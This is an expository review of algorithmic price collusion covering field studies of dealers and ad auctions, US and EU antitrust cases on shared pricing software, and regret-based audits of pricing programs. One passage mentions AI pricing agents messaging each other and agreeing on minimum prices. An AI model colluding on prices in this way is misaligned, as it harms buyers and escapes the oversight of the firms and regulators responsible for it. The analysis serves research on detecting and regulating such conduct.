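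Other evidence also suggests that a tool's design matters more than its sophistication. Bramante (2024), in a doctoral thesis, ran a custom repricing program against commercial ones on a live marketplace. The commercial tools were often simpler than expected, and simple tools could still behave collusively. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, asked people in a laboratory to build pricing rules on a dashboard like those commercial suppliers offer. They then added features such as warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from a language model. Most of these additions raised market prices, because participants chose higher starting prices and more cooperative rules.

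### High-frequency dealers on a Canadian exchange

None of these sellers took part in a quote auction. A stock exchange comes closer, because dealers there compete to offer the best price to each arriving order. In *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, Brogaard and Garriott (2019) studied Alpha, a Canadian exchange that opened in November 2008 with no high-frequency traders, which are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Eleven such firms joined over the next four years, at different times for each of 279 stocks. The order data did not name these firms, so Brogaard and Garriott identified them by how often they switched between buying and selling and how little of their daily volume they held overnight.

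If dealers compete on price and are equally well informed, two should be enough to bring spreads down to the competitive level, and a third should not lower them further. On Alpha, spreads kept falling after the second dealer started trading a stock. They were still around 1.75% after the third arrived, compared with about 1% for the same stocks on the larger Toronto Stock Exchange. Alpha's spreads matched Toronto's, at around 0.5%, only after the fourth arrived. Spreads were lower on both exchanges at that stage because these dealers prefer heavily traded stocks, so the comparison with Toronto is more informative than the fall in Alpha's spreads.

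To check that the firms caused the improvement, Brogaard and Garriott compared each stock with a similar one on Alpha that no new firm had just entered. They excluded the first firm to enter each stock, to measure competition between such firms. Trading costs for other investors fell after firms that mainly posted quotes entered, and the improvement grew over the next three months. Firms that mainly accepted other traders' quotes made little difference. The firms chose which stocks to trade, but recent market conditions did not predict when they would start.

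The dealer simulations by Colliard and colleagues also produced this gradual decline, with spreads falling steadily up to ten dealers. The match is suggestive, but several other explanations fit too. One is that tacit collusion becomes harder as sellers join. Brogaard and Garriott favour another, in which each firm chooses how much to trade, and they support it by showing that entry enlarged the market and took business from existing firms. They could not conclusively rule out price competition because they had no data on the firms' costs. The number of firms is also an imperfect count of competing dealers. Firms that entered a stock with no other such firms posted quotes for about 70% of their trades, but firms that joined six or more others did so for only 30%.

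Nobody knows whether any of these firms used learning programs. Alpha was also an open exchange, where every firm could see the best quotes. On a platform with sealed quotes, the number of dealers needed for a competitive price could be higher or lower.

### Advertising exchanges that changed the payment rule

Display advertising provides the closest thing to a field test of auction rules. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups of websites on an exchange run by Xandr switched from second-price to first-price auctions at different times. The exchange held hundreds of millions of auctions a day, and programs submit nearly all the bids in them. In *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021) compared websites that had switched with websites that had not yet switched.

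After the switch, the average price per advertisement jumped by 25–70% in most cases, whereas the simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz would suggest a collapse. After the three later switches, the increase tended to fade over the next 30 to 60 days, although the size of the decline depends on the statistical method. The last switch did not produce a clear jump under every method.

Goke and colleagues attribute the jump to bidders that were slow to adjust. If a bidder bids its full value of 1.00 and its nearest rival bids 0.70, it pays 0.70 under the second-price rule. After the rule changes, it pays 1.00 for the same bid, or 43% more, until it learns to bid less. In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers that used the exchange's own bidding program than for the others, which suggests that the program adjusted better.

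In *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023) found a similar result after another platform's switch. Bidders lowered their bids, but by less than the competition each of them faced would have justified. Goke and colleagues report that about half of the ads in that study still had bids that were too high three months later.

These bidders' mistakes benefited the seller, the opposite of collusion by mistake. This is probably because they came from auctions in which bidding full value was right, so incomplete adjustment left their bids too high. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs started with inflated estimates for every bid and tried them all, which made it easy to settle on low bids. For dealers, this suggests that the effect of a poorly learning program depends on its starting quotes. A program that starts from a competitive trader's past quotes could leave prices near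 that level, while one that starts from the quotes of a dealer without rivals could keep them high.

The adjustment also took weeks, in a market with hundreds of millions of auctions a day. The number of auctions would hardly have limited simple learning programs, so the delay seems more likely to have come from the time engineers took to rewrite the bidding software or advertisers took to notice their higher bills.

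Not every exchange gained, even at first, and Bichler and colleagues mention some that reported significant revenue losses after switching. Bidders learning to bid too low could have caused these losses, but so could changes in advertisers' budgets or advertisers moving to other exchanges. Goke and colleagues had only daily totals for each pair of website and bidder, with no losing bids, so they could not tell whether bidders responded to one another.

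Sellers on shopping sites often bid for advertising as well as set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) combines simulations of such markets with data from Amazon. When searching takes customers a lot of effort, learning programs can coordinate on prices below the competitive level, probably because low advertising bids reduce sellers' costs. Shoppers, sellers and the platform can then all gain. Simulations in which sellers choose only a price may miss this effect.

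### What a study of a bond platform would need

No published study seems to have observed reinforcement-learning programs raising prices in a live quote auction. The petrol study comes closest to observing learning, but its stations post public prices. The Canadian and advertising studies cover markets where the best quote or bid wins, but neither identifies learning programs or finds that they colluded.

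Most field research on bond platforms has studied questions other than collusion. Fermanian and colleagues, for example, used requests for quotes sent to one bank to study how dealers and clients behave. One bank's records are not enough to determine whether its rivals quoted above the competitive level or responded to a price cut. The platform has much more data because it receives every quote.

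A convincing study would need the platform's complete record of requests, including losing quotes and requests that ended without a trade. It would also need estimates of the bond's value at the time of each request and of what each dealer expected to lose to better-informed clients. Without those estimates, a wide spread could reflect risk rather than collusion. Most importantly, the study would need to identify which quotes came from a learning program, what information the program received, and when it was still exploring, all of which the firms keep secret.

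With those records, researchers could improve on the petrol study. Panels change between requests, so the same bond will sometimes go to a panel with no learning programs, sometimes to one with a few, and sometimes to one with only learning programs. If prices rose only when the whole panel used learning programs, as margins did at the petrol stations, the programs would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to allow for clients who choose their panels deliberately, for example by asking particular dealers when a bond is hard to trade.

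Even this comparison could not distinguish tacit collusion from collusion by mistake. Researchers would need a live deviation test, in which some dealers quote lower prices on a random share of requests and the platform records the extra profit and the rivals' later quotes. In the market that Colliard and colleagues simulated, a hundred trials were almost always enough to show that undercutting from a price of 5 is profitable. If every request were alike, a dealer that received one every five minutes could run a hundred trials in about a trading day. Real requests differ in bond, size and client, so the test would take much longer. Even if the results suggested that rivals punish undercutting, researchers would still need the dealers' messages to rule out an agreement, because on Nasdaq phone calls, not quotes, revealed how dealers kept spreads wide.

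## Antitrust law and the need for an agreement

The Nasdaq dealers' telephone calls mattered because US antitrust law punishes agreements, not high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts read all three terms as requiring some form of agreement between separate firms. Without one, a seller may charge as much as buyers will pay, and its rivals may charge the same.

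An agreement needs no signature or conversation. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to set a minimum ticket price at cheaper cinemas. Each distributor could see that the others had received it. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy, although nobody proved that the distributors had talked to each other. Lawyers call this a tacit agreement, and it is illegal. Tacit collusion in the economists' sense is different, and the Supreme Court described it in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful".

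### What two quotes of 10 would prove

People who sue over price fixing rarely have a recording of the agreement, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. Parallel prices are not enough, because sellers with similar costs and customers often change their prices together. The plaintiff also needs what US courts call plus factors. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit named a motive to fix prices, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances.

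The two sellers with a cost of 6 who both quote 10 each have a motive, since each earns 2 at this price and nothing at the competitive one. Each also seems to act against its interest, because a quote of 9 would earn 3. But the same is true of any two sellers that sensibly fear a price war, and the Third Circuit accepts that in a market with few sellers these two factors may show only that the firms watch each other. The remaining factor is signs of a conspiracy, which two programs that never exchanged a message do not provide.

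Collusion by mistake fits the self-interest factor better than tacit collusion does. If a rival would punish a cut to 9, staying at 10 is the profitable choice. A program that stays at 10 because it never learned what 9 earns is giving up profit, and a lawyer could argue that only a conspiracy would explain that. The seller's best defence would be its training records, which could show the mistake.

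In 1962, Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic reason for requiring an agreement. He argued that a court that condemned tacit collusion would have to either set prices itself or order each seller to price as if its rivals would not react, which no sensible seller can do. Pricing programs weaken this argument a little, because a court could order a firm to change its program's code or withhold some data from the program.

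European law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and also concerted practices, which the Court of Justice defined in 1972 as coordination short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. The firms must still have some direct or indirect contact. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the court refused to infer a concerted practice from parallel prices unless nothing else could plausibly explain them. UK law uses the same two terms.

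Even slight indirect contact can support a finding of agreement. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system used the system's messages to tell agencies that it would cap online discounts at 3%. The court let the authorities presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in the coordination, unless they had distanced themselves from it.

### A shared program in Atlantic City

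The *Cornish-Adebiyi* plaintiffs rented rooms from casino-hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey, from June 2018 onwards. They claim that the hotels, including Caesars, Harrah's, Tropicana, the Borgata and the Hard Rock, fixed room rates through Rainmaker, a set of pricing programs now owned by the software company Cendyn. The case is still at an early stage, so the appeals judges had to assume that the guests' allegations were true and decide only whether those allegations made an agreement plausible.

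According to the guests, the process worked like this:

1. Each hotel's booking system continuously sent Rainmaker its current prices and occupancy, which were not public.
2. The program analysed these figures along with the same kind of data from the hotel's competitors.
3. Several times a day, it recommended a rate for each hotel and loaded it into the hotel's system.
4. A manager who wanted a different rate needed special permission, meant for extreme circumstances, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode the program.

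The guests say the hotels followed the recommendations 90% of the time. That figure comes from Cendyn's own statements about its clients, so Cendyn may have exaggerated it to promote its product.

Prices rose while occupancy fell. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. But at the Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, occupancy mostly rose and rates showed no clear trend.

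The trial judge dismissed the case in September 2024. The guests had alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors (the spokes) collude through a common partner (the hub). Such a conspiracy requires an agreement among the competitors themselves (the rim), and the judge found none. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years and could reject its prices, and the judge read the complaint as not alleging that Cendyn pooled their data.

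On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, reversed the dismissal. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) treats the allegation about pooled data as central to the ruling. The judges read the complaint as alleging that the program processed each hotel's private figures together with its rivals', and that every hotel knew this and knew that the others knew. A hotel could then accept a high recommended rate without worrying that a rival would undercut it. In the court's view, that shared understanding could supply the missing rim, the agreement among the hotels.

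They also rejected the other objections. The start dates mattered little, because the alleged conspiracy lay in continuing to hand pricing over to the same program. A right to override the program did not help the hotels if they almost never used it. And the guests could not be expected to explain exactly how the software worked before they had seen internal documents.

The judges reasoned that a casino-hotel with empty rooms has more reason than an ordinary hotel to cut its rates, because cheap rooms bring in gamblers. Since these hotels did not cut their rates, the judges wrote that "we can think of no other explanation" than collusion. That seems too strong, because their own footnote cites state reports in which rooms' share of the industry's revenue rose from 11% in 2017 to 19% in 2019. Each hotel may have had its own reasons to care more about room prices.

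The court borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, acting head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2017. Under that test, if a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. The judges added that they had not decided how Cendyn's software works, and the guests will have to prove much more at the next stage.

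### The same software in Las Vegas

A year earlier, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had ruled for hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used the same software, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). The plaintiffs there also began by claiming that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the program. The trial court dismissed that claim, and the plaintiffs dropped their appeal of the dismissal. They argued instead that the separate licences between Cendyn and each hotel, taken together, had raised prices.

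The court rejected this argument because an ordinary licence does not stop hotels from competing. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels what their guests like. The hotels may all improve their offers and charge more, but each still wants to win the others' customers. Hotels do not break the law by separately deciding to use software they know their rivals use.

Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), another law firm's note, presents the two rulings as a split between appeals courts and the Third Circuit as the first to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss. The split looks smaller when the facts are compared. The Las Vegas plaintiffs did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that sharing such data might have changed its analysis. The court also wrote that an agreement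 among competing hotels to follow a third party's advice would undoubtedly be illegal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026.

The Ninth Circuit left open a question that matters for automated dealers. It did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outside company binding control of its prices, even if no competitor agrees to anything.

### Rents and rivals' data

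The Justice Department's case against RealPage, the largest US supplier of software that sets apartment rents, provides an example of a government remedy. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two RealPage programs used private data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, to recommend rents. It also alleges that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings, and that features called guardrails overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents.

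The DOJ and RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under its terms, RealPage's software may use only the landlord's own private data and public information to recommend a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The existing models may not use any location narrower than a state, and future models trained on private data may not use any location narrower than the whole country.

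RealPage also may not make it harder for a landlord to reject a recommended rent, and any limit on price changes has to apply equally to increases and decreases. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years. Cases against landlords have continued separately. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that a judge approved a deal in June 2026 in which LivCor, one of the landlords, agreed to pay nine states $7 million.

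None of these terms would restrict a dealer program that learns only from its own quotes, wins and losses, since the settlement leaves landlords free to use their own data of this kind.

### What independent dealers do not share

| | Common pricing vendor | Rivals' private data in each price | Contact about pricing | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic City hotels | Yes | Alleged | Alleged discussions about avoiding price wars | Claim may proceed |
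| Las Vegas hotels | Yes | Not alleged | Claim of an agreement dropped | Dismissed |
| RealPage and landlords | Yes | Alleged | Alleged user meetings | RealPage settled |
| Independent learning dealers | No | No | No | No case |

The programs that Colliard and colleagues simulated fall in the last row. A plaintiff's only evidence against them would be their high prices.

In real quote auctions, a bond platform already tells the winning dealer a rival's price, known as the cover price. This alone is unlikely to amount to an agreement, because the price arrives after the trade, it doesn't identify the rival, and each dealer uses it separately. These auctions would be closer to the hotel cases if the platform or a software company trained one pricing tool on every dealer's private quotes and sold it to all of them. If the dealers also knew that their rivals followed the tool's quotes, the arrangement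 would look much like the one alleged in Atlantic City.

The firm's documents could also matter. A dealer is allowed to decide alone to keep a slow-learning program, which Colliard and colleagues found profitable, but not to agree on it with a rival. An email in which two trading desks promised each other not to upgrade would be ordinary evidence of price fixing.

The legal question is harder when pricing programs can write to each other, as Anthropic's pricing agents did when they agreed on minimum prices. US law is unsettled on whether a firm has agreed to something that only its software discussed. By contrast, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors hold a firm responsible for its pricing program much as it would be for an employee.

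### Should the law drop the requirement?

Economists define collusion by the sellers' strategies, but courts look for an agreement because they cannot observe a manager's strategy. A pricing program's strategy, however, is in its code. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington therefore proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties outright, whether or not their owners ever communicated.

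To find the properties that lead pricing programs to high prices, researchers would train programs in simulated markets and compare those that end at high prices with those that end at competitive prices. They would then prohibit the suspect properties in the simulation and see whether competition returned. An authority could check a real program by reading its code or by feeding it invented market data and recording its prices.

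Later experiments have made the plan look harder to carry out. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that a response that looks like punishment may not be. A ban on punishing price cuts could also catch a shop that honestly matches its competitors' offers. And it would miss collusion that arises by mistake, because an inspector would find no punishment scheme.

Others think that existing law is enough. Ohlhausen's Bob test reflects this view by treating software as a new way of doing something that was already illegal. Its supporters can point out that no published study has found independent learners raising prices in a live quote auction, and that a broad rule could punish firms for using useful software. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that sided with the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would be breaking the law.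 The Third Circuit replied that its case involved much more than that, but it also agreed with researchers who warn that current doctrine may not be ready for future technology.

This view works well for the hotel and rent cases but does little for a client of independent dealers. If high prices arise without any contact, as they did among the Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues, existing law gives no grounds for punishment. Defenders of this view have to assume that such prices are rare or short-lived, and there is little evidence for or against this.

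A more radical approach would regulate the outcome. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argued in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) that the law should condemn coordinated high prices however firms achieve them, because the harm to buyers is the same. Alexander MacKay and Samuel Weinstein argued in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) that regulators should instead restrict the features that let fast software raise prices without collusion, such as automatic responses to rivals' prices.

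For sealed quotes, a ban on responding to rivals' prices would change nothing, because the programs never see those prices before they quote. Kaplow's approach could in principle reach independent dealers, but someone would have to establish the competitive price, which on a bond platform depends on each dealer's inventory and how much its clients know. One way to avoid estimating that price is to check whether a dealer's program missed easy profits, a shortfall called regret. Even with a good measure of regret, a rule against such mistakes would be unusual in antitrust law, because it would penalise a seller for earning less than it could have.

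### Statutes and guidance

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, and coercing another firm to adopt the price it recommends. The definition would not cover two dealers with separately built programs, but it might cover two that bought the same product. Even then, a plaintiff would have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

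The statute's change to court procedure may matter more to dealers. Plaintiffs under California's antitrust law no longer need to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A client that sees parallel high quotes might therefore get far enough in a lawsuit to demand the dealers' code and training records, even if the case later failed for lack of an agreement.

New York's law, in effect since December 2025, covers only rented housing, so it would not apply to bond dealers. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that gathers data from two or more owners and uses it to recommend rents or other terms. A landlord whose software learned only from that landlord's own tenants would not be covered. The law goes further than California's in that it does not require proof that the landlords talked to each other. RealPage sued to block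 New York's law, arguing that it violates free speech.

A bill in Congress, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, would let courts presume an agreement when competitors share private data through a pricing algorithm. Independent learners share no such data, so the presumption would not apply to them either.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and later asked for public comments on a replacement. New guidelines could explain how the agencies view shared pricing tools and data exchanges. They cannot remove the need for an agreement, because Congress and the courts decide what the Sherman Act covers.

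The FTC also enforces a ban on unfair methods of competition, which can apply without an agreement. It tried to use this ban against makers of petrol additives that had each adopted practices such as announcing price rises well in advance. In 1984 an appeals court overturned the FTC's order, holding that it needed evidence that the companies had an anticompetitive purpose or had no independent business reason for the practices. A dealer that trains a program to earn more from its quotes has an obvious business reason for doing so.

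In the EU, the 2023 guidelines apply the ban on concerted practices to pricing algorithms but do not extend it to programs that only adapt to the market. In 2020 the Commission had consulted on a new power to intervene in markets at risk of tacit collusion, and mentioned algorithms that make prices more transparent as one source of that risk. It dropped the idea in favour of rules for large online platforms.

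The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can impose remedies on an industry without finding that anybody broke the law, if it finds after a market investigation that features of the market harm competition. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. Both powers could cover pricing programs that learn independently. For example, an authority could require a platform to show losing dealers the winning quote, or limit which data a program may use. Such investigations take a long time, and they usually lead to changes in the market rather than fines for past conduct.

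### Regulators that need no agreement

FINRA, which oversees US brokers and dealers under the SEC, already requires dealers to sell bonds to customers at fair prices. It judges the markup against the prevailing market price, which is normally close to what the dealer recently paid. The rule applies whatever the reason for an excessive markup, so it could cover a program that had merely failed to learn. But examiners would still have to decide how much of a wide spread compensates the dealer for risk, and the protection is weaker for some large institutions that buy riskier bonds.

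The SEC can also change the rules of trading, as it did for Nasdaq in 1997. It can change tick sizes, or the information that dealers receive after a trade, without proving that anybody colluded. Supervisors in the EU can also learn more than researchers can, because firms that use algorithmic trading have to notify their regulator, which can demand a description of their strategies and the limits placed on them.

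Electricity regulators go furthest. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must by law ensure that wholesale prices are just and reasonable, and under rules it has approved, grid operators replace some generators' offers with cost-based estimates. The operator of the grid covering much of the mid-Atlantic region does this when a power line is full and demand behind it could not be met if the generator and the two largest other suppliers all withheld their power. The test applies whether or not these suppliers have agreed to act together. In the simulated market of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, a rule of this kind could cap the offers without anyone having to distinguish tacit collusion from ordinary market power.

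## Screens and audits that could detect collusion

A regulator that can act without proving an agreement still has to find the markets where sellers charge too much. How well it can do this depends on what it can access. Prices are the easiest data to get but the hardest to interpret. With a seller's logs, an auditor can see which profits the seller's program passed up, and with access to the program, the auditor can also test how it responds to a price cut.

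### Prices and quotes alone

Variance screens flag sellers whose prices move less than their costs. If two sellers hold a price of 10 while their cost varies between 5 and 7, something other than cost is setting the price. On a bond platform, every quote follows the bond's value, so the screen would have to use the half-spread instead of the quote.

With learning programs, a steady price mostly shows that exploration has ended. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats the choice of learning settings as a game between firms and proposes a statistical test of market prices. The investigator simulates prices for competing firms, for colluding firms and for programs whose exploration fades, then uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to see which simulation the real prices resemble. In this framework, competing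 firms keep exploring and their prices look alike, while firms that collude over their settings have clearly different price patterns. Prices with no noise fit neither case and could be competitive or monopolistic. For example, the second-price bidders of Banchio and Skrzypacz were competing, and they all settled on 0.95. The test works only if the investigator can simulate the right costs and demand.

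Screening for wide spreads is riskier still. Wu and colleagues note that a wide quote may compensate a dealer for volatility, losses to better-informed clients or inventory risk, so a venue that reacts to every wide spread would also punish dealers for covering real risks. A screen could copy their simulated venue and concentrate on low-risk periods, but it would still not account for clients who know more than the dealer in a calm market.

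Some screens look for missing prices. Christie and Schultz, for example, found that Nasdaq dealers avoided odd eighths. These gaps can have innocent causes, such as a coarse tick or a preference for certain numbers, like 2.99 over 3.00. The basic dealer programs of Guarino and colleagues permanently stopped quoting some prices after a run of bad luck, so a gap can also come from a learning mistake specific to one dealer.

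An investigator can also look for a jump in margins when sellers adopt pricing software, as in the German petrol study, but something else may have changed at the same time. For example, a dealer may automate its quotes because trading in a bond has picked up or because it has new risk limits, and either could move the spread. The dealer programs that Colliard and colleagues simulated raised their quotes quickly when risk rose and lowered them slowly afterwards, but this pattern also occurs in ordinary product markets.

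### Missing bids in Japanese procurement

Tests on sealed tenders can do more, because the authority keeps the losing bids. In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) studied about 7,100 municipal and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan. For each bid, they divided the difference from the lowest rival bid by the reserve price, the most the authority would pay. If bidders were competing, some should have lost by a very small margin, but hardly any did.

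It is suspicious if the next-lowest bid is almost never close to the winning bid, because the winner could bid slightly more, win nearly as often, and earn more each time. In a competitive auction, raising a bid by 1% has to reduce the chance of winning by at least 1%, or bidders would keep raising their bids. Parts of the Japanese data violate this condition, whatever the bidders knew about one another. A likely reason is that cartel members who are meant to lose bid well above the chosen winner to make sure they lose.

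Small cuts in bids also looked profitable. Many losing bids were within 2% of the winning bid, so a firm that bid 2% less would have won about four times as often. The cut would have raised its expected profit unless its cost was above roughly 97% of its original bid.

Other evidence points to collusion. The gap was much clearer among bids above 90% of the reserve price than among those below 80%. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data, and the gap disappeared in three of them once the investigation began. The fourth group, which supplied pre-stressed concrete, at first denied the charges and seems to have kept colluding for a while. Chassang and colleagues also ruled out two innocent causes, rounded bids and later price renegotiation. They stress that bidders can fail the test without having colluded.

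Their method assumes that winning one auction does not change a firm's costs in the next. Dealers break this assumption whenever they trade, because each trade changes their inventory. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021) address a related problem in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*. Cartels often take turns winning or let the previous contractor win again, but cost differences can produce the same patterns. They therefore compare only winners and losers whose bids were very close. Under competition, these firms should be similar, so costs can't easily explain a systematic difference in who won last time.

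Firms can also learn to pass screens for collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi tracked firms after an intervention and found that their bids no longer failed a test for bid-rigging, but their evidence suggests that the firms were still colluding and hiding it.

Learning programs would probably leave no gap between bids for a screen to detect, since the simulated dealers of Colliard and colleagues ended every run on equal quotes. Checking whether a small price cut would have raised a seller's profit is more promising. If two sellers both quote 10 and split the sales, a seller that cuts to 9 doubles its sales and earns more unless its cost per unit is at least 8.

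### A seller's own logs

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) turns this check into an audit that needs only one seller's records. When the two sellers with a cost of 6 both quote 10 for 100 requests, each earns 200. Either seller would have earned 300 by quoting 9 against the same rival quotes. Its regret is therefore 100, or 1 per request, and it fails any audit that tolerates less regret than that.

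The comparison gets harder when a seller uses several prices. Calibrated regret is the most a seller could have gained per round by replacing each of its prices with another one, using the same replacement every time:

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\right], \qquad u_t(p) = (p-c)\,x_t(p).$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in round *t*, σ is the replacement rule, *c* is the seller's cost, and $x_t(p)$ is how much the seller would have sold at price *p* given its rivals' quotes.

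A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit only with that of the best single price. It can miss collusion when a seller knows something about its clients. Suppose 50 of the 100 clients will pay up to 10 and the others up to 8, and seller A can tell them apart. Its rival always quotes 10. A quotes 10 to the first group, sharing that trade with its rival, and quotes 8 to the second group. It earns 200 in total. No single price would have earned more, so A's external regret is zero. But A would have earned 250 if it had quoted 9 whenever it quoted 10, so its calibrated regret is 0.5 per request.

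If every seller's calibrated regret, also called swap regret, shrinks to zero, prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller gains by switching from any price it quotes, given what that price reveals about the others. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* recommends that regulators require pricing programs to meet this condition. A coarse tick still leaves some room for prices above cost, since two sellers with a cost of 6 who both quote 8 have no regret.

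The calculation holds rivals' quotes fixed, so two sellers quoting 10 fail the test whether they fear a price war or never learned that 9 earns more. This is an advantage for a client, but the result does little to establish the agreement that a court needs.

### Hidden quotes and years of data

A losing dealer that never learns the winning quote cannot calculate what a quote of 9 would have earned. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the program to choose its prices partly at random and log the probability of each one. The auditor divides each sale by the probability of its price. If a program quotes 9 in 1% of requests and sells every time, each of those sales counts as 100.

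The estimate is right on average but very noisy. Over 100 requests, the program would try 9 once on average, and one try gives the correct profit of 300. There is a 37% chance that it never tries 9, which makes the estimate zero. If it tries 9 twice, the estimate is 600.

To guarantee a reliable verdict, Hartline and colleagues need this many rounds:

$$T = 2\log\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2.$$

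There are *k* possible prices, the highest is $\bar p$, and the program uses each with probability at least $\underline{\pi}$. A seller with regret of at most *r* passes and one with regret of at least 2*r* fails, each with probability 1 − α. (Here α is the chance of error, not a learning rate.)

For the two sellers at 10, with five prices, *r* = 0.5, a 5% chance of error and a minimum probability of 1%, the formula gives about 1.4 billion requests. A dealer that receives one every five minutes of the trading day would need more than 50,000 years to collect them. The audit would still need about 5 million requests for a program that chose among the five prices at random. These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, and an easy case needs far fewer. If clients always buy, a handful of quotes at 9 would show that undercutting raises profit. Hartline and colleagues accept that the requirement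 is large and see the audit as better suited to busy online markets.

A seller can make almost any good program auditable by having it pick a random price in a small share of rounds (5% in this example). The random prices might themselves lower prices overall, as constant exploration may have done for the dealer programs of Colliard and colleagues.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that the seller use every price. For a price missing from the log, the auditor assumes the highest sales the data allow. Since a higher price cannot sell more, these are the sales at the nearest lower price the seller did use. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes that every client would have bought.

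This puts the burden of proof on the seller, so a competitive seller can fail the audit. A seller that always quotes 10 against a rival at 10 still has an apparent regret of 1 per request. A competitive seller that always quotes 7 against a rival at 7 sells to half the clients and earns 0.5 per request. Its log has no evidence that it would have sold less at 10, so the auditor assumes it would still have sold to half the clients at that price, for a profit of 2 per request. Its apparent regret is therefore 1.5, higher than that of the seller at 10. To pass, it has to quote higher prices occasionally and record that they lose.

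### Costs the auditor does not know

An auditor usually knows only a range for the seller's cost, and the seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost in that range. If the range includes 8, the two sellers at 10 pass, because at that cost each would earn 100 over 100 requests either by sharing the trade at 10 or by taking all of it at 9.

Hartline and colleagues show that learning algorithms that charge high prices can pass a regret audit if the auditor does not know their costs. They simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 in 100 runs of a million rounds each. Most runs ended with prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if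 the auditor considered 0.3 possible. They propose investigating which costs are reasonable in that market, and suggest that suppliers of pricing software could log the cost each seller enters.

The audit assumes one fixed cost, which is a serious weakness for auditing dealers. A dealer's cost changes with its inventory and with who is asking, and because of adverse selection it also depends on the quote itself. An auditor could use the realised profit on each trade instead of a fixed cost, but luck would add even more noise. An auditor that accepted every risk a dealer might plausibly cite would pass almost any spread.

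### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues show in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can approach the monopoly level even when neither seller punishes the other. One seller first adopts a no-regret program, whose external regret shrinks to zero. The second seller then chooses any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would, and this policy need not react to the first seller.

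The running example shows how this works if sellers can quote any price. Seller A uses a no-regret program. Seller B ignores A and draws each quote at random between 7.47 and 10, so that the chance of its quote being above a price *p* is

$$\frac{1.47}{p-6}$$

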